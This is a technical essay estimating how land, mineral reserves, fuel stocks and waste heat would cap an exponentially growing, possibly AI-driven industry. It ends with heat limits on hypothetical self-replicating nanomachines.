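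Bare desert and rock make up about a fifth of the land, farms and pastures about a third, and forests over a quarter. The sixth doubling would use slightly more than all the bare ground, and the seventh would need farmland or forest. After the eighth, the remaining land would be only slightly larger in area than the ice sheets. Farmers can grow some crops between rows of panels, but not under a film that covers the ground completely.

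The sunniest land would also run out first. NLR's *Utility-Scale PV*, a data page from a US government energy laboratory, sorts 4.6 million square kilometres of US land by sunshine. Solar plants run at 33.5% of capacity in the sunniest class, which covers only 6% of that land, and at 21.1% in the cloudiest. The last panels built would therefore still deliver nearly two-thirds as much electricity as the first.

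Developers build solar plants on farmland even though deserts still have room. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025) finds that 86% of the large solar plants in its US study region stand mainly on agricultural land. In the western US sample, 38% of the sites used to be cropland. Flat fields are easy to build on, and the area used is still small. A paper described in pv magazine Australia's *Solar may cover the world’s electricity demand with 0.3% of its land* (2023) concludes that land may limit solar power locally but not on a larger scale. Sarah Marie Jordaan, who led the western US and worldwide studies, says in McGill University's *Making solar power’s land use more efficient* that reaching net-zero emissions with high solar growth needs a "negligible" amount of land globally.

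These conclusions are right for the amounts of energy people are likely to use. Kopparapu and colleagues estimate that 10 billion people could live well on 750 EJ a year, which would take 3% of the land even at the low power density they assume. Land becomes a serious constraint only for an industry that keeps growing for several doublings beyond what people need.

### Deserts and the open sea

The Sahara alone could supply about 470 TW if the film covered all 9 million square kilometres and received 260 W/m² of sunlight. That is four and a half doublings from present world power use. Kopparapu and colleagues chose the Sahara because it is close to the equator and has few clouds, but they note that about 20 dust storms a year cut the available light. They add that no large area of the Earth is uninhabited and that solar farms can destroy fragile desert ecosystems.

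Dust also settles on the panels. At Noor Abu Dhabi, 1,400 robots clean them twice a day without water. A film pinned to the ground would be harder to keep clean, and drifting sand could bury it.

An industry that grew this large would probably have to move its factories to the deserts. Sending the power 3,000 km instead would raise the energy payback time of Binder's grid from 10 days to 28.

At 40 W/m², the sea's 361 million square kilometres could in principle supply about 14,000 TW. Land and sea together would give about 20,000 TW, ten doublings from today. Including the sea more than triples the area but adds fewer than two doublings.

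Those two doublings would be hard to get. Most floating solar farms today are on lakes and reservoirs. In the open ocean, waves would tear a thin film, salt water would corrode the wiring, and anchoring would be difficult because the average depth is nearly 4 km. The panels would also shade plankton, which carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis.

### Elements that run short

The industry would run short of some elements long before panels covered the land. Binder compared the materials in a 1,000 km grid with storage to the world's reserves, the deposits that mines could profitably work today. Dividing each element's reserves by the mass needed per terawatt gives the power at which that element would run out if nobody used it for anything else.

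| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) | Power when reserves run out (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Lead | 61 | 95 | 1,600 |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

Binder puts the limit for iodine and caesium at about 100 TW and the limit for tin near 1,000 TW. The first limit is only two or three doublings from today, so a fast-growing industry would reach it within months. Binder thinks a different perovskite recipe should be able to avoid the caesium limit.

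Iodine is harder to replace, but seawater contains at least 90 billion tonnes of it, at about 0.06 grams per tonne of water. Each square metre of film needs about 2.4 grams, so the industry would have to process 40 tonnes of seawater per square metre. Lifting that much water by ten metres takes 3.9 MJ, nearly as much energy as making the film. This would add almost two days to the grid's payback time of 10.4 days, a modest increase for removing the limit on iodine.

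Binder's figures suggest that copper reserves would run out when panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, and all known resources before they covered half, although he expected copper to last until they covered most of it. Aluminium is a good substitute. It takes twice as much energy per kilogram to produce as copper, but a wire of equal resistance needs only half the weight, so the change would add almost nothing to the energy payback time. Transformers wound with aluminium would have to be bulkier. Nickel is a smaller worry, since almost all of it goes into a thin mesh in the batteries, and that mesh could perhaps be made of plated steel instead.

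Ordinary silicon panels avoid iodine and caesium, but silver would limit a much larger industry that still used silver contacts. At about three grams of silver paste per square metre, the world's silver reserves of roughly 0.6 million tonnes would be enough for less than 10 TW of average output. According to pv magazine Australia, the 2023 paper found that raw materials may limit thin-film panels but not silicon ones, which does not hold for such an industry. Manufacturers have already begun to replace silver with copper.

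Recycling matters little during fast growth but becomes essential afterwards. Binder's panels last a year, so an industry that had stopped growing would lose its whole stock of these elements every year unless it recovered them from worn-out film.

### Fuels

Fuels store energy compactly, so power stations that burn them need very little land, but the wells and pipelines that supply the stations can need much more. *Understanding the Life Cycle Surface Land Requirements of Natural Gas-Fired Electricity* sampled about 500 sites in a Texas gas field and found that gas power takes 0.62 m² of land per megawatt-hour, counting everything from the well to the power station. Large solar plants worldwide take 0.41 m² per megawatt-hour over their lifetimes. But pipelines account for 74% of the gas figure, and farmers can usually plant crops above a buried pipe. Coal and uranium mines and fusion plants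 would not need a dense network of wells.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists the world's fuel resources. Its printed figure of 48 EJ for annual gas production should be 148 EJ, because only that value matches the paper's figure for the energy in the remaining gas. The other rows are consistent, and the table uses the corrected figure.

| Fuel | Present use (EJ per year) | Resources (EJ) | Years at present use |
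|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 178 | 578,000 | 3,200 |
| Oil | 193 | 33,400 | 170 |
| Natural gas | 148 | 27,400 | 190 |
| Uranium | 31 | 5,620 | 180 |
| Deuterium | – | 15.8 trillion | – |

The table's fuel figures are for resources, which include deposits too costly to exploit today. The oil figure equals about 6,200 billion barrels, four times the 1,500 billion that Binder counts as remaining. Proven coal reserves are about a twentieth of the coal in the table. The uranium figure, by contrast, understates the available energy because it assumes today's reactors, which release less than 1% of the energy in natural uranium. Reactors that released nearly all of that energy could get over 800,000 EJ from the same ore, more than from all the coal in the table.

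Seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, per cubic metre. Fusing all the deuterium in a litre of seawater would yield as much energy as 350 litres of petrol. No power plant does this yet, and fusing deuterium with itself is harder than fusing it with tritium, as most fusion projects plan to do. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation also assumes that the industry extracts all the deuterium in the oceans.

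Even so vast a stock adds surprisingly little time to exponential growth. If an industry uses energy at a rate D today and its use grows at a rate r, then after a time t it has consumed D(e^(rt) − 1)/r in total. Setting this equal to the stock R and solving for t gives the time until the fuel runs out:

t = ln(1 + rR/D)/r

Deuterium would last 25 billion years at the world's present energy use of 633 EJ a year, but only 34 years for an industry that starts at that level and doubles its use every year. Doubling every year corresponds to a continuous growth rate, r, of 0.693 per year. Multiplying 25 billion years by r gives 17 billion, whose natural logarithm is 23.6, and dividing that by r gives 34 years.

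| Growth of energy use | Coal, oil, gas and uranium last | Deuterium lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | 25 billion years |
| 2.4% a year, the average of the past 75 years | 135 years | 840 years |
| Doubling every year | 9.5 years | 34 years |
| Doubling every month | 13 months | 3.1 years |

Deuterium holds about 25 million times as much energy as all the other fuels together, but a factor of 25 million is only about 24.5 doublings. For the same reason, errors in resource estimates hardly matter for a fast-growing industry. If there were twice as much coal as geologists think, it would last about one more doubling time.

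Nachtrieb and Smith apply the formula to growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres. At that rate, deuterium would last about 147 years. They hold the growth rate constant, though they list reasons it might fall, such as higher energy prices and more efficient computers. Their result is best read as showing that such growth must stop, rather than predicting when it will.

The size of a fuel stock matters much more after growth ends. An industry that levelled off at 6,000 TW, the most that panels on land could supply, would use up the table's coal, oil, gas and uranium in about three and a half years. Deuterium would last 80 million years at the same power.

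Fossil fuels are therefore most useful for powering the early doublings, when the industry most needs energy to build its first solar farms. Growing all the way to 6,000 TW on fossil fuels at one doubling a year would burn about 270,000 EJ of fuel, mostly coal, and release roughly ten times as much carbon dioxide as people have emitted so far. Deuterium could not carry the growth much further than sunlight could. In the 34-year example, the industry would need two million times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun by the end, but its waste heat would stop it decades earlier.

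## How waste heat caps total power use on Earth

Deuterium could power an industry far larger than the Earth could cool. Waste heat can leave the planet only as infrared radiation, and the Earth radiates more only if it gets warmer. The heat ceiling is the total power use at which waste heat would warm the planet by a stated amount. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, trace the idea to the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that if human energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, its heat would rival the energy the Earth receives from the Sun in less than 200 years.

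### The planet's energy balance

The Earth receives an average of 340 W/m² of sunlight and absorbs 70% of it, or 238 W/m². To stay at a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount back to space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is a constant and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). At the Earth's average temperature of 288 K, or 15°C, the surface radiates 390 W/m². Greenhouse gases and clouds send part of this back down, so only 61% escapes to space.

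Balbi and Lingam add waste heat to the balance. If S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 W/m²), A the Earth's albedo, Q the waste heat per square metre and τ the share of the surface's radiation that escapes, then

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

Dividing this by the same equation without Q removes τ and σ. The result is the warming ΔT above the original temperature T₀:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

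For small amounts of heat, this is very nearly

ΔT/T₀ ≈ Q/((1 − A)S)

One degree is 0.35% of the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 K. Because radiation rises as the fourth power of temperature, a planet one degree warmer radiates 1.4% more, which is 3.3 W/m². Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is 1,700 TW. The world now uses 20 TW, or 0.04 W/m², so power use could double 6.4 times before its heat warmed the planet by one degree.

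The table applies the full formula to larger amounts of warming. The effects are ones that Balbi and Lingam collect from other research.

| Warming | Effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Total power (TW) | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | Less than the warming since 1900 | 3.3 | 1,700 | 6.4 |
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 10,400 | 9.0 |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for people and other mammals | 42 | 21,500 | 10.1 |
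| 42°C | The Earth may start to lose its oceans to space | 172 | 88,000 | 12.1 |
| 85°C | Surface at the boiling point of water | 432 | 220,000 | 13.4 |

Seven doublings of power use would take Earth's surface from one degree of warming to boiling. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) puts the possible limit to energy use on Earth at around 10,000 TW, close to the 6°C row.

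### Climate feedbacks

The formula treats the planet's albedo and the share of radiation that escapes as constant, but both change as the planet warms. Air holds about 7% more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, for each degree of warming. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam accept that their formula therefore underestimates the warming.

Greenhouse gases give a rough idea of the error. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 W/m², and the central estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so each degree takes about 1.3 W/m² rather than 3.3. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, the ceiling for one degree falls from 1,700 TW to about 660 TW, five doublings above present use. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (Cowern and Ahn, 2008) equates nearly 3 W/m² with 3 to 4°C of warming, which would put the ceiling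 at roughly 400 to 500 TW.

Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, added waste heat to a full climate simulation. They distributed each country's non-renewable energy use by population density and released it as heat into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere. Waste heat averaged 0.028 W/m² globally in 2005, and they projected 0.06 W/m² for 2040 and 0.19 W/m² for 2100. Continent-wide warming, of 0.4 to 0.9°C, occurred only in the 2100 scenario, which is equivalent to just under 100 TW.

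Spread evenly over the globe, 0.19 W/m² would warm the planet by only about 0.15°C, even with feedbacks. The continental warming is larger because people release most of their heat in a few regions. By estimates from the 2000s, the Netherlands gave off 4.2 W/m² and Japan 2.1 W/m². The simulation found significant local warming wherever the heat exceeded 3 W/m². An industry that released 660 TW on land would give off slightly more heat per square metre, averaged over all land, than the Netherlands did.

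Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against these simulations. Using 1.2 W/m² for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100, they calculated a warming of 0.36°C, compared with the simulated 0.44 to 0.54°C. They call this good agreement, but it is a weak test of a global formula because two errors partly cancel. The formula leaves out feedbacks, which makes its answer too low, and the winds that carry heat away from a warm region, which makes it too high.

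Newer simulations have not changed the estimates much. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019), in *Nuclear power to tackle climate change?*, modelled a civilisation that keeps growing on nuclear power. Drawing on their work and Flanner's, Balbi and Lingam put the warming from continued growth at up to about 1°C within a century. Waste heat may also change the weather indirectly. *Anthropogenic Heat Release Due To Energy Consumption* (2023) finds that it reduces low cloud over Europe, which lets in more sunlight. Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013), in *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming over northern Asia*, argue that energy use in 2006, at 15.8 TW, could disturb atmospheric circulation and change temperatures far from where people used the energy.

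The global effect of waste heat is still tiny. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* puts waste heat in 2005 at about 1% of the energy that greenhouse gases were adding. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute gives 3%, but compares waste heat with the rate at which the planet is still gaining heat, which is smaller because the planet has warmed and now radiates some of the extra energy back to space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) predicts that accumulating heat will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. That estimate extrapolates from the planet's whole energy imbalance, nearly all of which comes from greenhouse gases, so it is not evidence about the heat from AI or industry.

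### Heat from fuels and from sunlight

Burning fuel or splitting atoms releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it adds to the planet's heat. If a power station turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity, each joule of electricity adds 2.9 joules of heat, some at the station and the rest where people use the electricity. With climate feedbacks included, one degree of warming therefore allows only about 230 TW of nuclear electricity. Coal and gas would cause that much warming much sooner through their carbon dioxide.

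Wind and water power add no heat, as Flanner and colleagues point out, because friction would have turned the motion they capture into heat anyway. Geothermal plants add some by bringing heat to the surface faster than it would rise naturally.

Solar panels add heat only when they reflect less light than the ground they cover. Cowern and Ahn give the extra heat as

(albedo of the ground − albedo of the panels) × sunlight × area

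The formula has no separate term for electricity because the electricity's energy is already counted in the absorbed light. Sending the electricity to a distant city changes where the heat is released but not the total.

Balbi and Lingam use the same idea and calculate that perfectly black panels on a planet with an albedo of 0.3 add only 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power. But they count all the light the panels absorb as usable power. Real panels convert 20 to 25% of it to electricity, so black panels would add 1.2 to 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity, and panels that reflect 5% of the light would add 1.0 to 1.25 watts.

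The table assumes panels that, like Binder's film, reflect 5% of the sunlight and deliver 20% as electricity after all losses. The last two columns give the electricity supply at which the extra heat would warm the Earth by one degree.

| Source of electricity | Albedo of the ground | Extra heat per watt delivered (W) | Supply at 1°C, no feedbacks (TW) | Supply at 1°C, with feedbacks (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
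| Nuclear or other heat engine, 35% efficient | – | 2.9 | 590 | 230 |
| Solar, bright desert | 0.40 | 1.75 | 970 | 380 |
| Solar, ordinary desert | 0.30 | 1.25 | 1,350 | 530 |
| Solar, grass or crops | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2,250 | 880 |
| Solar, forest | 0.12 | 0.35 | 4,800 | 1,900 |
| Solar, open sea | 0.06 | 0.05 | no practical limit | no practical limit |

The heat figures for solar power are somewhat high because, without panels, air and clouds would have absorbed some of the light reflected by the ground or sent it back down. Even so, the sunniest sites are the worst for heat. Forested sites would add less heat, but clearing them would release carbon dioxide.

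Covering all bare desert and rock with the film would deliver about 1,200 TW and add about 1,500 TW of heat, enough to warm the Earth by 0.9°C without feedbacks or 2.3°C with them. Covering all the land, at an average albedo of 0.2, would deliver 6,000 TW and warm the Earth by 2.7°C without feedbacks or nearly 7°C with them. A solar-powered industry would therefore cause serious warming at least a doubling or two before it ran out of land.

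### Solar farms the size of deserts

A very large solar farm can warm or cool its region, depending on how much sunlight the ground reflected before. In the Sahara, which gets about 260 W/m² of sunlight, the film would export 52 W/m² as electricity. If the sand had an albedo of 0.35, the film would absorb 78 W/m² more than the sand did, leaving 26 W/m² to heat the desert. At an albedo of 0.25, the film would absorb an extra 52 W/m² and export all of it, so the desert would get no extra heat. Cowern and Ahn put the albedo of hot, flat deserts between 0.25 and 0.45, so both cases are realistic.

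This may be one reason studies of solar farms disagree. Balbi and Lingam cite several that find regional heating and several that find cooling, and they warn that predictions for very large areas are highly uncertain. Even where a solar farm adds no heat to the desert around it, it heats the planet as a whole. At an albedo of 0.35, covering the entire Sahara with solar panels would add about 700 TW of heat, warming the Earth by 0.4°C without feedbacks and about 1°C with them.

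Such averages leave out changes in wind and rainfall. Hot ground can draw in moist air from the sea, and if the resulting rain let plants spread, the plants would darken the desert further.

### The ocean's delay

Power use growing 1% a year from 20 TW would reach the 660 TW ceiling in about 350 years. An industry that doubled every year would get there in five years, and one that doubled every two weeks would get there in ten weeks. These times assume that the Earth warms as soon as the heat is released, but the sea takes years to warm.

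Winds stir roughly the top 70 metres of the ocean. Warming this layer by one degree takes about 10²³ joules, as much heat as 660 TW releases in five years. While an industry grows, some of its heat goes into this layer and only the rest has to escape to space. If its power use grows at a rate λ, the warming also grows at λ, so the power at which the planet has warmed by one degree is

P = 660 TW × (1 + 5λ)

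where λ is per year and the 5 stands for five years.

| Growth of power use | Power when warming reaches 1°C (TW) | Time from 20 TW, ignoring the ocean | Time from 20 TW, with the ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 690 | 350 years | 360 years |
| 2.4% a year, the average of the past 75 years | 740 | 146 years | 150 years |
| Doubling every year | 2,900 | 5.0 years | 7.2 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | up to 60,000 | 10 weeks | up to 23 weeks |

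The delay in warming hardly matters for slow growth, though the deep ocean would lengthen it slightly. For an industry that doubles every two weeks, the delay allows up to six or seven more doublings, but probably fewer, because the heat enters the air first and takes time to reach the sea. The atmosphere has about a twentieth of the heat capacity of the ocean's top 70 metres. If none of the heat reached the water, the air would warm by one degree after about 15 weeks, when power use would be roughly 3,500 TW.

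The delay also makes it easy to overshoot, because the industry's owners could not rely on measured temperatures to decide when to stop growing. An industry that doubled every year and stopped growing at 2,900 TW would have warmed the Earth by only 1°C at that point, but if it kept running at that power, the warming would continue towards 4.5°C. At 60,000 TW, the top of the ocean would warm by about 18°C in the first year, so a fast-growing industry could use that much power only briefly.

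### Time to the boiling point

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C, which they call the Kelvin Limit. The time is k/r, where r is the growth rate of energy use and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must grow. They find that k is about 10, which gives about 1,000 years at 1% annual growth and about 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of data centres.

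The value of 10 is slightly too high because the formula was given a starting temperature of 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth appears to radiate when seen from space. A limit on surface temperature should start from the surface's own temperature, 288 K, which gives a k of 9.3 and a time of 62 years at 15%.

Applying 15% growth to all the world's energy use is a bigger problem. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.05 TW. At 15% growth, their use would take about a century to reach 220,000 TW, about 40 years longer than if all energy use grew at that rate. Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation also omits the heat limit. In it, solar panels cover the land by about 2100 and fusion keeps growing until deuterium runs out in 2200, long after the surface would have passed 100°C.

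*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, objects that 67 years is an upper bound, because people could not live on the Earth long before its surface reached 100°C. By the balance formula, growth of 15% a year from 20 TW would bring 12°C of warming after about 47 years, some 15 years before boiling. As the post also points out, the calculation omits the energy needed to build 15% more data centres every year, but even if construction raised energy use by 50%, the date would come less than three years sooner.

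In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), the economist Wim Naudé applies the limit to growth driven by AI. He calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would bring the oceans to the boil in about 414 years, or about 26 years if artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year. The 26-year figure is based on the growth rate of the economy, but he assumes that energy use grows only nine-tenths as fast, at 31.5%, which gives 30 years.

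In either case the oceans would boil later than calculated, because the calculation gives the temperature that the surface would eventually reach, and with growth this fast the surface would still be far from it. Thirty years of such growth would release only enough heat to warm the whole ocean by about 4°C on average. The surface would be much hotter than the depths, and the land would become uninhabitable well before any of the sea boiled.

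The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath goes further in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, arguing that explosive growth of AI cannot lead to explosive economic growth, because computing will always need a significant amount of energy and because more efficient computers lead people to compute more. Both points are reasonable, but he does not estimate how close the limit is. If the heat ceiling were five doublings away, the world could use more than 30 times as much energy as it does now, so even a fast-growing industry could expand greatly before reaching it.

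### Shulman on heat as the last limit

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), the independent researcher Carl Shulman considers an automated economy that has overcome its other limits. He says it could build any number of nuclear plants, and "the limitation we would run into would just be heat release". The interview's introduction describes heat as the hardest limit to engineer around.

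Waste heat would limit nuclear power long before land or fuel ran out. Whether it also limits solar power first depends on where the panels go. Shulman suggests that people could harvest 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which he thinks would supply about a million watts per person. That means at least 10,000 TW, the same supply that Davidson and Hadshar assume and more than panels on land could deliver. Nuclear plants that released 10,000 TW of heat would warm the Earth by 6°C without feedbacks, and by perhaps 15°C with them. A 10,000 TW supply is compatible with a livable climate only if most of the panels float on the dark open sea, or if people find a way to reflect sunlight elsewhere.

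### Reflecting sunlight away

Painting the ground white could cancel the heat from solar panels in deserts. Panels on sand with an albedo of 0.3 absorb an extra 25% of the sunlight compared with bare sand, while painting the sand to an albedo of 0.8 reflects an extra 50%, so one square metre of white ground offsets two square metres of panels. Cowern and Ahn expected the white area to be only about a tenth of the panel area for very efficient panels. But in their formula the ratio does not depend on efficiency, and it could hardly fall below a third even if the white surface replaced dark ground.

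Using a third of the desert for white surfaces would reduce a solar industry's final size by about half a doubling, much less than the doublings it would gain. Offsetting 660 TW of heat from nuclear plants would take about 5 million square kilometres of white desert, over half the Sahara. Dust would darken the surfaces, so machines would have to clean them constantly.

Cowern and Ahn also propose panels that reflect the light they cannot use. In an ordinary panel, light with too little energy to move an electron just heats the material. A mirror behind a thin active layer would send it back out. In their simplified model, cells that use only green, blue and violet light reflect more light than the desert they cover, so they cool the planet while generating power. But they need more land for the same output because they don't use red or infrared light. Binder's two-layer film makes the opposite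 trade-off.

Cowern and Ahn also propose generating electricity from the temperature difference between warm surface water and the cold deep sea. Such plants convert only about 6% of the heat they take in, so they move nearly 16 joules into the deep ocean for every joule they deliver. In Cowern and Ahn's model, powering the world this way would have a cooling influence on the climate by 2100. But the model ignores the slow return of heat to the surface. A fast-growing industry would also soon warm the deep ocean enough to reduce the temperature difference the plants need.

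Other proposals would reduce the sunlight Earth absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention aerosols in the atmosphere, shades in space and moving Earth to a wider orbit. To offset 660 TW of heat, a shade would have to block about 0.5% of sunlight. Offsetting 10,000 TW would take about 8%, and each doubling of power use would double the share that must be blocked. Balbi and Lingam note that solar panels would also receive less light. Aerosols fall out of the air within a year or two, so if the spraying stopped, the warming would return quickly.

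### Using less energy, or moving away

Greater efficiency lets an economy produce more with the same heat, but an industry that doubles every two weeks would use up a tenfold improvement, or 3.3 doublings, in about seven weeks. The room for improvement also differs greatly between activities. The best steel and aluminium plants already use energy within about a factor of two of the thermodynamic minimum, so better smelting would allow only about one doubling of output for the same heat.

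Computing has far more room for efficiency gains. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat (the Landauer limit), and today's chips use far more than that. Naudé replies that these gains are finite, so if the number of operations doubles every two years, energy use must eventually double with it.

Shulman proposes moving the work off the planet. Computer chips do not have to be near the people who use their results, and he estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much sunlight and capacity to shed heat as the Earth. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) likewise suggests moving AI data centres into space, where radiators could release their heat directly. Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a technological species: expanding beyond its home planet, levelling off,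 or destroying itself by overheating.

Very little industry would have to stay on Earth to meet people's needs. Kopparapu and colleagues allow 750 EJ a year, or 24 TW, for ten billion people. Even if all of it came from fuel, the waste heat would warm the Earth by less than 0.05°C.

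## Microscopic replicators and the heat they release

An industry that doubles every year would take years to reach the heat ceiling, so heat limits its size more than its growth rate. Machines that copied themselves much faster would reach the ceiling within hours, and heat would then limit their growth rate. Freitas analyzed this extreme case in his 2000 paper on microscopic replicators, popularly called "gray goo". These hypothetical machines, which nobody knows how to build, would consume living matter as both fuel and raw material for copies of themselves.

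*What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) distinguishes replicators limited by the speed of their chemistry from those limited by their energy supply, such as bacteria in deep-sea rock that take about a year to double. Freitas's machines would have plenty of energy at first. He estimates that living matter on land holds about 100 MJ of usable chemical energy per square metre, ten times what bright sunshine delivers in an eight-hour day. The machines would not have to build solar panels, so they would have no energy payback time.

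### A copy every 100 seconds

Freitas estimates that the simplest machine able to survive on its own would contain about 70 million atoms. Its two arms, based on a design by the engineer Eric Drexler, would each make about a million placements a second, and the machine could copy itself in about 100 seconds. At that pace, the descendants of one machine would use up all the carbon in living things, enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators, in just over two hours.

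Drexler proposed a 1 kg desktop factory fed with a solution of small organic molecules. Freitas and Merkle calculate that it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts.

Heat makes these speeds hard to sustain. If a machine releases 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram it builds, and builds its own mass every 100 seconds, each kilogram of it gives off a megawatt, as much as 500 electric kettles.

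### Drexler's energy figures

Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ/kg is for ordinary, irreversible chemistry in a system not designed to save energy. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the same figure as about 1,000 zeptojoules (zJ, 10⁻²¹ joules) per atom, so the system would waste close to the energy of one strong chemical bond on every atom.

Drexler also gave a theoretical figure a thousand times lower, 0.1 MJ/kg or about 1 zJ per atom. Reaching it would take machines that bring atoms together so gently that they recover nearly all the energy of each bond they form. Nobody has designed a complete replicator that works this way.

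Turning hydrocarbons and oxygen into diamond-like parts is a controlled form of burning that releases about 15 MJ of heat per kilogram of product. A factory could convert some of this energy into electricity, but the electricity would become heat wherever it was used. Freitas expects that joining the finished parts into larger structures would probably take another 13 MJ/kg.

The one detailed design, Freitas and Merkle's microscopic assembler, would need at least 3.8 million MJ/kg, far more than either of Drexler's figures. The range given earlier, 3,800 to 15,000 MJ/kg, comes from another part of their book, where the device's stated mass is a thousand times too large for the number of atoms in it. If the assembler wasted only one bond's worth of energy on each bond it made, it would need about 57 MJ/kg. Freitas and Merkle therefore put its energy efficiency at about 0.001%, though they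 expect later designs to be more efficient. The assembler would take about 12 days to copy itself.

Freitas compares Drexler's figures with living plants, which he puts at 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. That figure overstates the efficiency of plants because it comes from an estimate of the energy needed to turn carbon dioxide into sugar, about 794 zJ per molecule of carbon dioxide, and nearly all of this energy stays in the sugar. Photosynthesis needs at least eight photons of red light per molecule, or about 115 MJ per kilogram of carbon. By that measure, plants are no more efficient than Drexler's irreversible chemistry.

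### The shortest last cycle

Freitas considers the last replication cycle, in which the machines double their numbers for the final time. The Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by radiating more than it absorbs from the Sun, and how much more depends on how hot it gets. The shortest possible cycle is the heat released divided by this extra radiation:

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here t is in seconds, E is the heat in joules and T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth's surface radiates, and the second is the sunlight it receives. The formula treats the planet as almost perfectly black and ignores greenhouse gases, so with no replicators it gives 281 K (8°C), compared with the real average of 288 K.

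If Earth warmed by 4°C, to 285 K, it would radiate an extra 10,000 TW. Freitas puts the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Converting it into replicators at 100 MJ/kg would release 5 × 10²³ joules, which would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds to radiate away at that rate. This gives his estimate of about 20 months.

| Average surface temperature | At 0.1 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
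| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 8 weeks | 19 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 320 K (47°C) | 1 hour | 5 days | 46 days |
| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 500 K (227°C) | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 3.5 days |

Freitas regards 373 K as an important threshold because water boils at that temperature, and the machines would probably need liquid water for their chemistry. Wood begins to burn at 500 K.

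### How exponential growth ends

Until heat limits growth, the population doubles at regular intervals, and its heat output doubles with it. Once the heat output reaches the maximum for the chosen temperature, the machines can build only a fixed number of kilograms per second. Growth then becomes linear, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

If the machines release 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram they build and the temperature limit is 300 K, they can release at most 52,000 TW and so build about 500,000 tonnes a second. Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds reach this heat limit when their total mass is about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the mass of living things.

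| Mass of replicators (kg) | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 × 10¹² | 2.7 hours |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ | 11 days |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 weeks |

A single machine's descendants would reach the heat limit in less than two hours, then take months to complete the last 17 doublings. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself instead of 100, reaching the limit would take 19 hours, but the months that follow would hardly change. The replication time therefore has almost no effect on the total time, which is the heat released divided by the power the planet can shed.

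Freitas estimates that the last 17 doublings would take about seven months, twice the length of the last cycle. This counts some of the heat twice, because he assigns the heat from converting all 5 × 10¹⁵ kg to the last cycle, although half the machines already exist when it begins. The correct total is just under four months, and the times in his table are best read as the length of the whole process.

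### Too little fuel for 20 months

The 20-month estimate has a bigger problem, because living things do not contain enough energy to release that much heat. Freitas puts the energy in all living things at about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat his calculation assumes. At 100 MJ/kg, that energy could build about 10¹⁵ kg of replicators, which happens to be close to the limit set by carbon. Machines that also used sunlight could build more, but using sunlight would add little heat because the Earth absorbs most of it anyway.

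If the process releases 10²³ joules, allowing 4°C of warming lets it finish in just under four months instead of 20 months. Freitas notes that the real Earth radiates heat less readily than the black planet in his formula, which would lengthen the time by about 40%, to just over five months. Climate feedbacks would lengthen it further if they took effect in that time.

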